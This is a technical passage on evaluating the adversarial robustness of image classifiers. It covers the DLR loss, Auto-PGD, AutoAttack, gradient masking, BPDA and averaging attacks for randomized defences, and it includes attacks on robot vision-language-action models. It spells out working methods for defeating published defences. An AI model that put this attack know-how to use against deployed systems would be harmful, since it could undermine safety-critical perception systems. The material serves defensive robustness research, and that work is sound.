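It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. But it depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the label: multiplying all logits by ten leaves every prediction as it was. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With the logits sorted as $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)} \ge \dots$, it is

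$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If a network outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.14, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers the cross-entropy to about 0.000000002 and the margin loss to −20, but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. Scale matters because the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero when a network is very confident.

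On 43 deterministic models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, Croce and Hein compared six versions of PGD with each of the three losses. The version that most often did best used momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. The models' average robust accuracy against it was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The two margin-based losses did almost equally well on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

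### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD chooses the step size itself, so the attacker sets only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole box, and reduces it when progress stalls. If $P$ stands for the projection and $\eta$ for the current step size, one $\ell_\infty$ update is

$$u^{t+1} = P\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = P\big(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

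The last term is the momentum, which steadies the attack while the steps are long.

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The checks become more frequent because early steps explore the box, while later ones refine a promising point.

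Halving the step size would also help in the worked example, where ordinary PGD keeps alternating between losses of 0.96 and 0.9975. If the attack restarts from (1, 0.25) with a step size of 0.0625, a quarter of the original, it reaches (1, 0.1875) in one step and raises the loss to 0.9998.

Auto-PGD improves on fixed-step PGD by less than a better loss does. It lowered the average robust accuracy on the 43 models to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR, 0.84 and 1.94 points below the fixed-step version. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the fixed-step version lowered accuracy by more than four points. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which an extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

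### AutoAttack

Even a well-tuned gradient attack can fail on a particular model, so Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two different kinds of attack. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps without restarts.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
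- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Attacks that targeted specific wrong classes usually lowered accuracy more than untargeted attacks did. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 48.41% under the ordinary DLR attack with five restarts and 35.93% under the targeted version.

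The table shows four of Croce and Hein's results as percentages of images classified correctly. Adversarial interpolation is a training method from 2019. A k-winners-take-all network keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
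| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The PGD-trained networks scored only one to three points below the original claims, so PGD had measured their robustness fairly well. For adversarial interpolation, changing the loss from cross-entropy to targeted DLR removed almost half of the apparent robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, removed most of its apparent robustness.

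AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the model's designers had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which takes much more computation. The most reliable of AutoAttack's four component attacks was the one using the targeted DLR loss, which was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while the one using cross-entropy was once 89 points worse.

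Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later results support this. For the k-winners-take-all network, RobustBench now lists a robust accuracy of 7.40%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Evaluators who shorten AutoAttack to save time get slightly higher accuracies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used a quarter of the test images, and reported results about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

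### AutoAttack for randomized models

Croce and Hein modified the attacks for classifiers that draw random numbers. Auto-PGD computes the gradient 20 times at the same point, with new random draws each time, and steps along the average. It uses two losses, both untargeted. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and it runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 to limit computation. Croce and Hein omit FAB because it stops on or very near the class boundary, where the next random draw can easily restore the correct label. They report the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy over five runs.

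They tested nine combinations of model and budget from three papers. Accuracy was lower than claimed in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. The accuracy of a defence by Yang and others, combined with adversarial training, fell from a claimed 52.8% to 26.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The accuracy of an ensemble by Wang and others fell less, from 51.48% to 45.56%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was the strongest single attack throughout. Square Attack had little effect, reducing the ensemble's accuracy from 82.39% on unmodified images to 78.61%.

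Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0, a variant of the classifier JEM, without averaging gradients and reused the same images on another variant, JEM-10. JEM-10 labeled only 9.92% of the images correctly, far below its claimed accuracy of 47.6%, and its randomness hardly affected the outcome. Models with stronger noise are harder to attack with this version of AutoAttack, because 20 gradients may not be enough for a stable average.

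### Current robust accuracies

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unmodified images correctly. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network trained in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best models still use adversarial training, but with far more data and larger networks.

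Bunzel lists 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result. It belongs to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same WideResNet-94-16 to suppress small variations in its activations. This version was more robust than the original under AutoAttack. But a stronger Auto-PGD attack, which replaced the operation's derivative with a more useful approximation, reduced the figure to 73.10%. That is slightly below the unmodified network's result, so the whole apparent gain had come from making the gradient less useful.

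*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented by Wu, Song and colleagues in 2025, reports a higher figure that is not from the leaderboard. Their model reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unmodified images. It is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They trained it for 10,000 epochs with TRADES, a variant of PGD training that penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and the perturbed image. There is less reason to suspect a masked gradient here, because the network has no added operation like MeanSparse's, but the result comes from the model's own designers.

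Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training data, it reached 73.77% under the same attack, and its accuracy on unmodified images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 11.4 points above the previous record. They trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on small images with one-step PGD, then fine-tuned briefly on full-size images with three steps. In a test with a smaller model, using three steps from the beginning doubled the compute but left accuracy under 20-step PGD unchanged at 52.5%. Using only one step during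 fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 50.6%.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. When Bunzel compared the RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust ones were on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points less on ImageNet.

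## When the gradient of a deterministic model is uninformative

An input gradient is informative if following it raises the loss throughout the perturbation budget. Backpropagation guarantees much less, namely the slope at a single point. Take a model with one input, a budget of 0.031 and the loss

$$L(\delta) = 10\,\delta + 0.05\sin(1000\,\delta).$$

The loss climbs steadily apart from small ripples and reaches 0.32 near $\delta = 0.027$. Its slope, $10 + 50\cos(1000\,\delta)$, is 60 at the starting point but negative at 44% of all points. PGD with very short steps stops at the top of the first ripple, where the loss is only 0.067, even though every gradient it used was correct.

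Some networks, such as the Inception v3 model trained on Step-LL examples, learn gradient masking during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the model contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change with every random draw. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Shattered, vanishing and exploding gradients can all occur in a deterministic model.

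### Saturated softmax

For a two-class network with logit margin $m = z_y - z_j$, where $j$ is the wrong class, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The bracket contains the direction that the attacker wants. The fraction in front only scales it, which doesn't affect FGSM because FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. But at a margin of 120 the fraction is about $8\times10^{-53}$, and the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero for every entry of the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and so does PGD unless a random start lands where the margin is much smaller.

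An adversarial example may be close by even when the gradient is uninformative. Suppose the margin is 120 and is a linear function of 3,072 inputs, with a slope of 1.5 or −1.5 in each. Changing every input by 8/255 can then lower the margin by 3,072 × 1.5 × 8/255 ≈ 145, to −25, which causes a misclassification.

Rounding distorts the gradient at much smaller margins. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard 32-bit software rounds $1+e^{-m}$ to exactly 1 once the margin $m$ exceeds about 16.6. The true class's term in the gradient then becomes zero, while the terms for the other classes stay nonzero up to a margin of about 88. Between these two margins, the attacker follows only the gradient of the competitor's logit, $\nabla_x z_j$, which can point the wrong way. If brightening a pixel raises the competitor's logit at a rate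 of 1 and the true class's logit at a rate of 3, the attacker should darken the pixel, but following the rounded gradient brightens it.

More precise arithmetic only raises these thresholds. In 64-bit numbers, the true class's term disappears at a margin of 36.7. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that $e^{-x}$ becomes exactly zero at $x = 103.3$ in 32-bit numbers and $x = 744.4$ in 64-bit numbers. For $x$ between 88 and 103, the 32-bit value of $e^{-x}$ loses precision, and some hardware treats it as zero. At a margin of 120, a 64-bit gradient would therefore be nonzero but still lack the true class's term. The margin loss from the previous section avoids the problem because its gradient is $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$, without the fraction.

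Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced very large margins by design. The designer trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" such as 100, trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature, and removes the division at prediction time (described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). A margin of 1.2 in training becomes 120 at prediction time. Carlini and Wagner found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM failed on distilled networks because their gradients almost always rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by the temperature again before computing the loss restored the gradients. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) concludes that distilled networks are no more secure than ordinary ones.

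Ordinary training can also make gradients uninformative when the task is easy. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. PGD and Auto-PGD could not break every image on their three convolutional networks, even with no limit on the perturbation, because numerical instability had set gradients to zero. The attacks worked after Mahmood and colleagues adapted the DLR loss, which normally needs a third logit, to two-class models. The undefended PDF classifiers that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had a similar problem with flat scores, although Mahmood and colleagues believed that all earlier cases of gradient masking came from defences.

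Changing the loss is also an easy precaution. The ensembles in *Strength in Numbers* (2018) average their members' probabilities, and each member's softmax could saturate. The evaluation therefore included PGD on the members' logit margins, with the number of iterations doubled until accuracy stopped falling.

### Non-differentiable steps

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.68 becomes 1111110000. The code changes only when the value crosses a threshold. Its derivative is therefore zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so backpropagation can't pass a useful gradient through the code to the pixel. The designers wanted to break the local linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They also built an attack for the encoded values, and it left an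 encoded CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues attacked it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged in the forward direction, so the loss and the predicted label are exact. In the backward direction, the attacker substitutes a similar function that has a useful derivative. For thermometer encoding they replaced each jump with a ramp:

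$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\,0),\,1\big).$$

At 0.68, the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four a slope of 0, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six entries. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the seventh entry, which would switch on if the pixel rose by 0.03. But PGD only needs a direction that is right often enough over many steps, though BPDA typically needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. BPDA reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

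Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80% at a perturbation size of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than PGD training achieves without the encoding. The network had been trained against the weaker special attack, which didn't produce perturbations as strong as BPDA's.

If the non-differentiable step barely changes the image, the approximation can be the identity function. Let $g$ be JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of brightness levels, and $f$ the classifier behind it. Since $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker computes $g(x)$, takes the gradient of $f$ at that point and uses it to update $x$. This defeated both kinds of preprocessing. Also using the approximation in the forward pass worked far worse on some defences and not at all on others, because the attacker then optimizes against a different model from the one being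 defended. The stronger attack on MeanSparse in the previous section also relied on a substitute derivative.

### Long computations and moving targets

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at every stage. If each factor is 0.9, a computation with 1,000 stages shrinks the gradient to about $10^{-46}$ of its original size, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. If each factor is 1.1, the gradient grows by a factor of $2.5\times10^{41}$ and overflows.

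Defences that clean an image with a generative model often involve such computations. PixelDefend looks for a more probable image near the input before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole procedure, arguing that they would require too much computation and be prone to vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the procedure by using BPDA, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

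Defense-GAN was harder to break. It uses gradient descent to find the closest image that a generator $G$ can produce from some code $z$, then classifies that image. Athalye and colleagues first searched over $z$ for a generated image that looked like the original but received a wrong label. This change of variable, called reparameterization, requires only one pass through the generator. On MNIST it always found such an image, with perturbations about 1.4 times as large as those for the undefended network. These images would fool a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which would leave them unchanged, but the actual defence searches imperfectly and alters them, often restoring the correct label. BPDA on the actual defence succeeded on only 45% of images.

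A gradient can also be misleading when every operation is differentiable and numerically stable. One detector flags adversarial examples by comparing an input's distances to its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. The derivative shows how to move relative to the current neighbours, but it stops being useful as the input moves and other images become the nearest. The detector's designers added its score to an attack with no limit on the perturbation and reported a success rate of 0%. Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. With perturbations limited to 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified ones.

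### The ICLR 2018 defences

These cases come from a survey of ICLR 2018 papers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and some of these used randomness, so the attackers had to average over it. The new attacks completely defeated six of the seven under the threat models their designers had chosen, and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their claimed accuracies.

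The nine papers had passed peer review, and most of their evaluations included an iterative attack of some kind, so running PGD was clearly not enough to establish robustness. The count is weaker evidence about defences in general, since it covers a single year and excludes defences with proofs.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. None of these results would occur if the attack were close to optimal.

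An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it can try the one-step perturbation and then improve on it. If FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, PGD has probably become stuck, though its settings may also be bad. For example, ten steps of 1/255 cover at most 10/255, so with a budget of 16/255, PGD can do worse than FGSM even if the gradients are good. If the gradient is zero for both attacks, they do equally badly and comparing them is uninformative.

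A black-box attack should never be stronger than the best white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can run both. In the original evaluation of adversarially trained thermometer encoding, examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The designers thus had evidence that their white-box attack was too weak before anyone else attacked the model. A small difference, like Square Attack's two-point lead over Auto-PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, is less worrying.

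An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should succeed 100% of the time, because it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. On the strongest Defense-GAN model, an unlimited white-box attack through the unrolled computation succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the attack must have been broken. Reaching 100% is much weaker evidence that an attack works, because the attack may still miss adversarial examples when limited to changes of 8/255.

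If random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack has missed something easy to find. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. But random sampling rarely succeeds, even on very fragile models. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, which FGSM fooled easily, one perturbation with random signs has a chance below 1 in $10^{50}$ of changing the label.

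Finally, a larger budget should not make an attack less successful, since every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The success rate of a working attack normally rises with the budget until it approaches 100%, so a plateau well below that is suspicious. But plateaus can also have harmless causes. FGSM overshoots more as its step gets longer, and PGD with a fixed number of short steps cannot move far enough to use a larger budget.

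### Attacks that do not use the model's gradient

Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks provide independent checks, because masking the target's gradient does not stop them. The substitute model in a transfer attack should ideally have the same architecture as the target but no defence. A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the substitute may have been too different from the target. For instance, adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reduced the original network's accuracy far less than direct PGD did.

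One gradient-free option is Square Attack from AutoAttack. Another, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), with which Uesato and colleagues broke PixelDefend, estimates a gradient from pairs of forward passes. It draws a vector $v$ of random signs and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v .$$

The two points lie a distance $c$ away in every input, so the estimate reflects the trend of the loss over that distance and can smooth out small ripples. In the rippled example at the start of this section, a $c$ of 0.01 gives estimates between 7.3 and 12.7 at every point, which all have the right sign and are close to the underlying slope of 10.

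SPSA's gradient estimates are noisy. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have size 1, one pair of forward passes estimates each entry with an error of about 55. Reducing the error to 1 takes about 3,000 pairs per step, though an attack can often make progress with rougher estimates. The choice of loss also matters for gradient-free attacks. Above a margin of 16.6, standard 32-bit software computes a cross-entropy of exactly zero, so both forward passes may give the same loss. SPSA's estimate is then zero too, and the evaluator has to use the logits here as well.

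### Random-set neural networks

In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) report what they call remarkable robustness to adversarial attacks. Despite the name, their network draws no random numbers. It predicts how strongly the evidence supports each class and selected sets of classes, then converts these values into ordinary probabilities. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.53% without an attack and 59.97% under ten-step PGD at every tested perturbation size from 0.02 to 0.05, while the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell to zero under PGD.

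Manchingal and colleagues explain that the network makes correct predictions with a loss and gradient of zero, so the attack does not perturb the image. This is gradient masking, and it means the attack has not tested whether the network would label a nearby image differently.

The constant accuracy is also one of the five warning signs. It is partly an artefact, because ten steps of 1/255 reach at most 0.039, so the attack cannot use all of a 0.05 budget. But accuracy also stayed the same between 0.02 and 0.03, where the attack could use the larger budget. Comparing FGSM with PGD would not have revealed the problem, since accuracy under FGSM was similar, at 61.67% for a budget of 0.02.

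The result is unlikely to be real, because it would make a network trained without adversarial examples far more robust at 0.03 than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at about the same perturbation size. The published tests include only FGSM and ten-step PGD on the network's own training loss. Using a loss on the outputs before the final sigmoid, transferring adversarial examples from the ordinary network, or running Square Attack would quickly show how much of the 60% remains.

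### FGSM and PGD on robot controllers

The signs of an uninformative gradient are harder to interpret in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, and measured the share of simulated tasks the robot completed. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, maps the image directly to an action, while another, DeepThinkVLA, first writes out a plan.

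| Attack on the camera image | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 84.5% | 41.5% |
| Ten-step PGD, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Ten-step PGD, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% |

FGSM did no more damage to OpenVLA-OFT when its budget was four times as large. Someone who ran only FGSM would have seen this warning sign, but also a model that seemed robust. PGD at 4/255 did far more damage than FGSM at 16/255, so the gradients along PGD's path were informative even though the gradient at the original image was not. Overshoot probably doesn't fully explain FGSM's failure, because a smaller step of 2/255 also had almost no effect, leaving the model's success rate at 96.2%.

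Trinh and colleagues consider gradient masking refuted for this model and suspect curvature in the part of the network that outputs the actions. PGD's success supports them, but the two tests they cite add little. In the first, they averaged gradients over two slightly shifted and brightened copies of the image. In their detailed results, averaging changed each attack's own result by at most four points on three of four groups of tasks, and the gap between FGSM and PGD stayed wide, at 82.7% against 8.0% in one group. They write instead that averaging narrowed the gap to four points or less on those three groups. In the second, Square Attack left the success rate at 95.5%, but they gave it 100 queries, compared with up to 5,000 in AutoAttack, so it would probably have failed on any model.

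DeepThinkVLA's lead over OpenVLA-OFT under PGD deserves more suspicion, because it may partly reflect a weaker attack. At 4/255, ten gradient steps did no more damage than one, which suggests that PGD stalled, although the margins of error are eight to nine points. Trinh and colleagues also computed the FGSM perturbation with the model's original plan held fixed, then let the model write a new plan for the perturbed image. The FGSM attack therefore optimized against a different computation from the one that moved the robot.

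A third model, RD-VLA, passes its internal state through the same layers 12 times before acting. Such repeated computation can make gradients vanish, but it did not do so here. Trinh and colleagues backpropagated through all 12 rounds, and PGD reduced the success rate from 89.2% to 0.0% at a budget of 4/255. At the same budget, FGSM examples transferred from DeepThinkVLA reduced it only to 87.7%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected.

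## How randomness in the model misdirects the attack

An attack on a stochastic model can fail even when the gradient is exact for the random numbers used to compute it, because the model classifies the perturbed image with different ones. In the deterministic cases of the previous section, the attacker's gradient was missing, numerically wrong or valid only very close to the image.

Suppose a model with two inputs draws one of two linear networks, A or B, with equal probability. On the original image, both networks score the true class 1 higher than the only other class. A perturbation $\delta$ lowers this margin by $3\delta_1+\delta_2$ in A and by $-\delta_1+\delta_2$ in B, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.6. An attacker who draws B chooses (−0.6, 0.6), while one who averages the two networks' gradients chooses (0.6, 0.6).

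| Perturbation | Margin of A | Margin of B | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.6, 0.6), computed on B | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.6), computed on the average | −1.4 | 1 | −0.2 |

The perturbation computed on B works only if the model draws B again. If the model draws A, the correct label is safer than before. The example contains three effects that evaluations often run together:

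- **Noise in the gradient estimate.** An attacker who sees only B gets a direction that is useless against the average. More attack draws fix this, which is the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT), the remedy that Athalye and colleagues applied to randomized defences.
- **Mismatch between attack and inference draws.** Even the best perturbation against the average leaves B's label correct. No perturbation within the budget changes the label on both networks, so a model that answers with a single draw is right at least half the time, however many draws the attacker takes.
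- **A short average gradient.** The first gradient entries, 3 and −1, partly cancel and leave 1. A short average gradient is harder to detect among the noise. It also means that the average margin falls more slowly, even along the best direction.

### How often the sign is right

Noise affects FGSM only when it flips the sign of a gradient entry. Suppose one entry is normally distributed across draws, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. Averaging $n$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so the sign of the average is correct with probability $p=\Phi(0.1\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack moves the pixel the right way with probability $p$ and otherwise the wrong way, so to first order it achieves on average a fraction $2p-1$ of the possible increase in the loss.

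| Attack draws | Sign correct | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient behave like this, a perfect one-step attack at 8/255 raises the expected loss by 9.6. The rise is about 0.8 with one draw, 2.4 with ten and 6.6 with 100. If the attacker uses the margin loss and the average margin is 5, the attack fails with ten draws and succeeds with 100. Someone who ran only the ten-draw attack would wrongly record the image as robust.

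The sign's reliability depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so halving the mean while the standard deviation stays the same quadruples the number of draws needed. Real gradients have entries of very different sizes, which helps the attacker because the large entries contribute most to the loss and their signs become reliable with fewer draws. An entry with a mean of 0.5 and the same noise has the right sign 69% of the time with one draw and 94% with ten.

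The distribution need not be normal. *signSGD*, a method for training networks on several computers at once, has the same problem of noisy gradient signs. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) bounds the error for any noise that is symmetric and has a single peak. If $s$ is the absolute mean divided by the standard deviation,

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9s^2} & \text{if } s > 2/\sqrt3,\\[2mm] \dfrac12 - \dfrac{s}{2\sqrt3} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

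In the example, this guarantees a correct sign at least 79% of the time with 100 draws and 97.8% with 1,000.

### Averaging over PGD's steps

PGD normally uses new draws at every step, so some of the errors cancel along the way. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, therefore treat the attack as a stochastic optimization problem. For smooth, convex problems and a suitable step size, the error after $T$ steps is of the order of

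$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. With $\sigma=10$ and 100 steps, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 1, so almost all of the error comes from noise. Reducing the second term to 0.1 takes either 10,000 steps or 100 draws at each of the 100 steps. Neural networks are not convex, so this is only a rough guide.

An attack that takes a sign step after every gradient can be much weaker than one that averages the same number of gradients first. For the entry with mean 0.1, suppose PGD takes 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/50$ and draws one gradient per step. Each step has a 54% chance of going the right way, so the pixel moves on average only 16% of the way to the correct edge of the box. Averaging 100 gradients before taking a single sign step moves it 68% of the way on average. PGD would eventually hover around 88%, but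 only after well over a thousand steps.

Sign steps based on one random draw each can even go consistently wrong. Repeated steps act like a majority vote, which *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) points out helps only if each sign is wrong less than half the time. Symmetric, single-peaked noise meets this condition, and *signSGD* (2018) proves that voting speeds up convergence under such noise. But if, for example, a gradient entry is −0.1 in 90% of draws and 1.9 in the other 10%, its mean is 0.1 while its sign is wrong 90% of the time. Taking more one-draw steps then pushes the pixel more reliably towards the wrong edge of its allowed range, whereas averaging 100 draws before taking the sign gives the right direction about 94% of the time. Cross-entropy could produce such lopsided gradients, because they are tiny on draws where the network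 is confident and large on the few where it isn't.

Momentum is another way to average gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on a classifier that applies random image transformations and averages its predictions. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255. The model classified 89.04% of unmodified images correctly. An ordinary attack that averaged gradients over ten draws per step reduced accuracy to 70.79%, and their best attack, also with ten draws, reduced it to 6.34%. The best attack combined a margin loss on averaged logits, a reweighting of the gradient inside the network, and an optimizer that keeps several momentum terms. Accuracy was 51% without momentum and 23% with the new optimizer but the old loss.

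Among the losses compared, those with lower gradient variance produced stronger attacks. Most of the model's apparent robustness had therefore come from noise in the attack. Even the best attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, far more than the 10 to 100 steps common on deterministic models.

### An exact condition for linear classifiers

Däubener and Fischer derived a condition under which a perturbation computed on one set of draws fails on another. Call the attack draws $\mathcal A$ and the inference draws $\mathcal I$, and suppose that the model labels the original image correctly with both. For each wrong class $c$, let $m_c$ be the margin of the true class over $c$, averaged over the inference draws. If the scores are linear in the input, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin to

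$$m_c(x+\delta) = m_c(x) - \|\nabla_x m_c(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\alpha_c ,$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $-\nabla_x m_c$, the direction in which this margin falls fastest. The label stays correct if and only if every margin stays positive, so for every class with $\cos\alpha_c>0$,

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_c(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c}.$$

If the cosine is zero or negative, no perturbation in that direction can produce class $c$, however long it is. This happened in the two-network example when the attacker drew B and the model drew A.

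With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the class boundary is 0.5 away along the best direction. If the attack direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the best direction, the boundary is 2 away, so a perturbation of length 1 fails even though it is twice as long as necessary. Large margins and short gradients protect deterministic models too. Randomness also turns the attack away from the best direction, whereas on a deterministic linear model with two classes the attacker can follow the margin's gradient and get a cosine of 1.

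For curved scores, Däubener and Fischer add a term for the worst possible curvature. If $L$ limits how fast the margin's gradient can change, the label is guaranteed to stay correct when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_c(x)\|_2\cos\alpha_c + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2}$$

for every wrong class, or when the denominator is not positive. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the curvature may be milder than $L$ allows. The theorem defines $L$ for each score separately, but the difference between two such scores can bend twice as fast, so $L$ has to be a limit for the margin itself.

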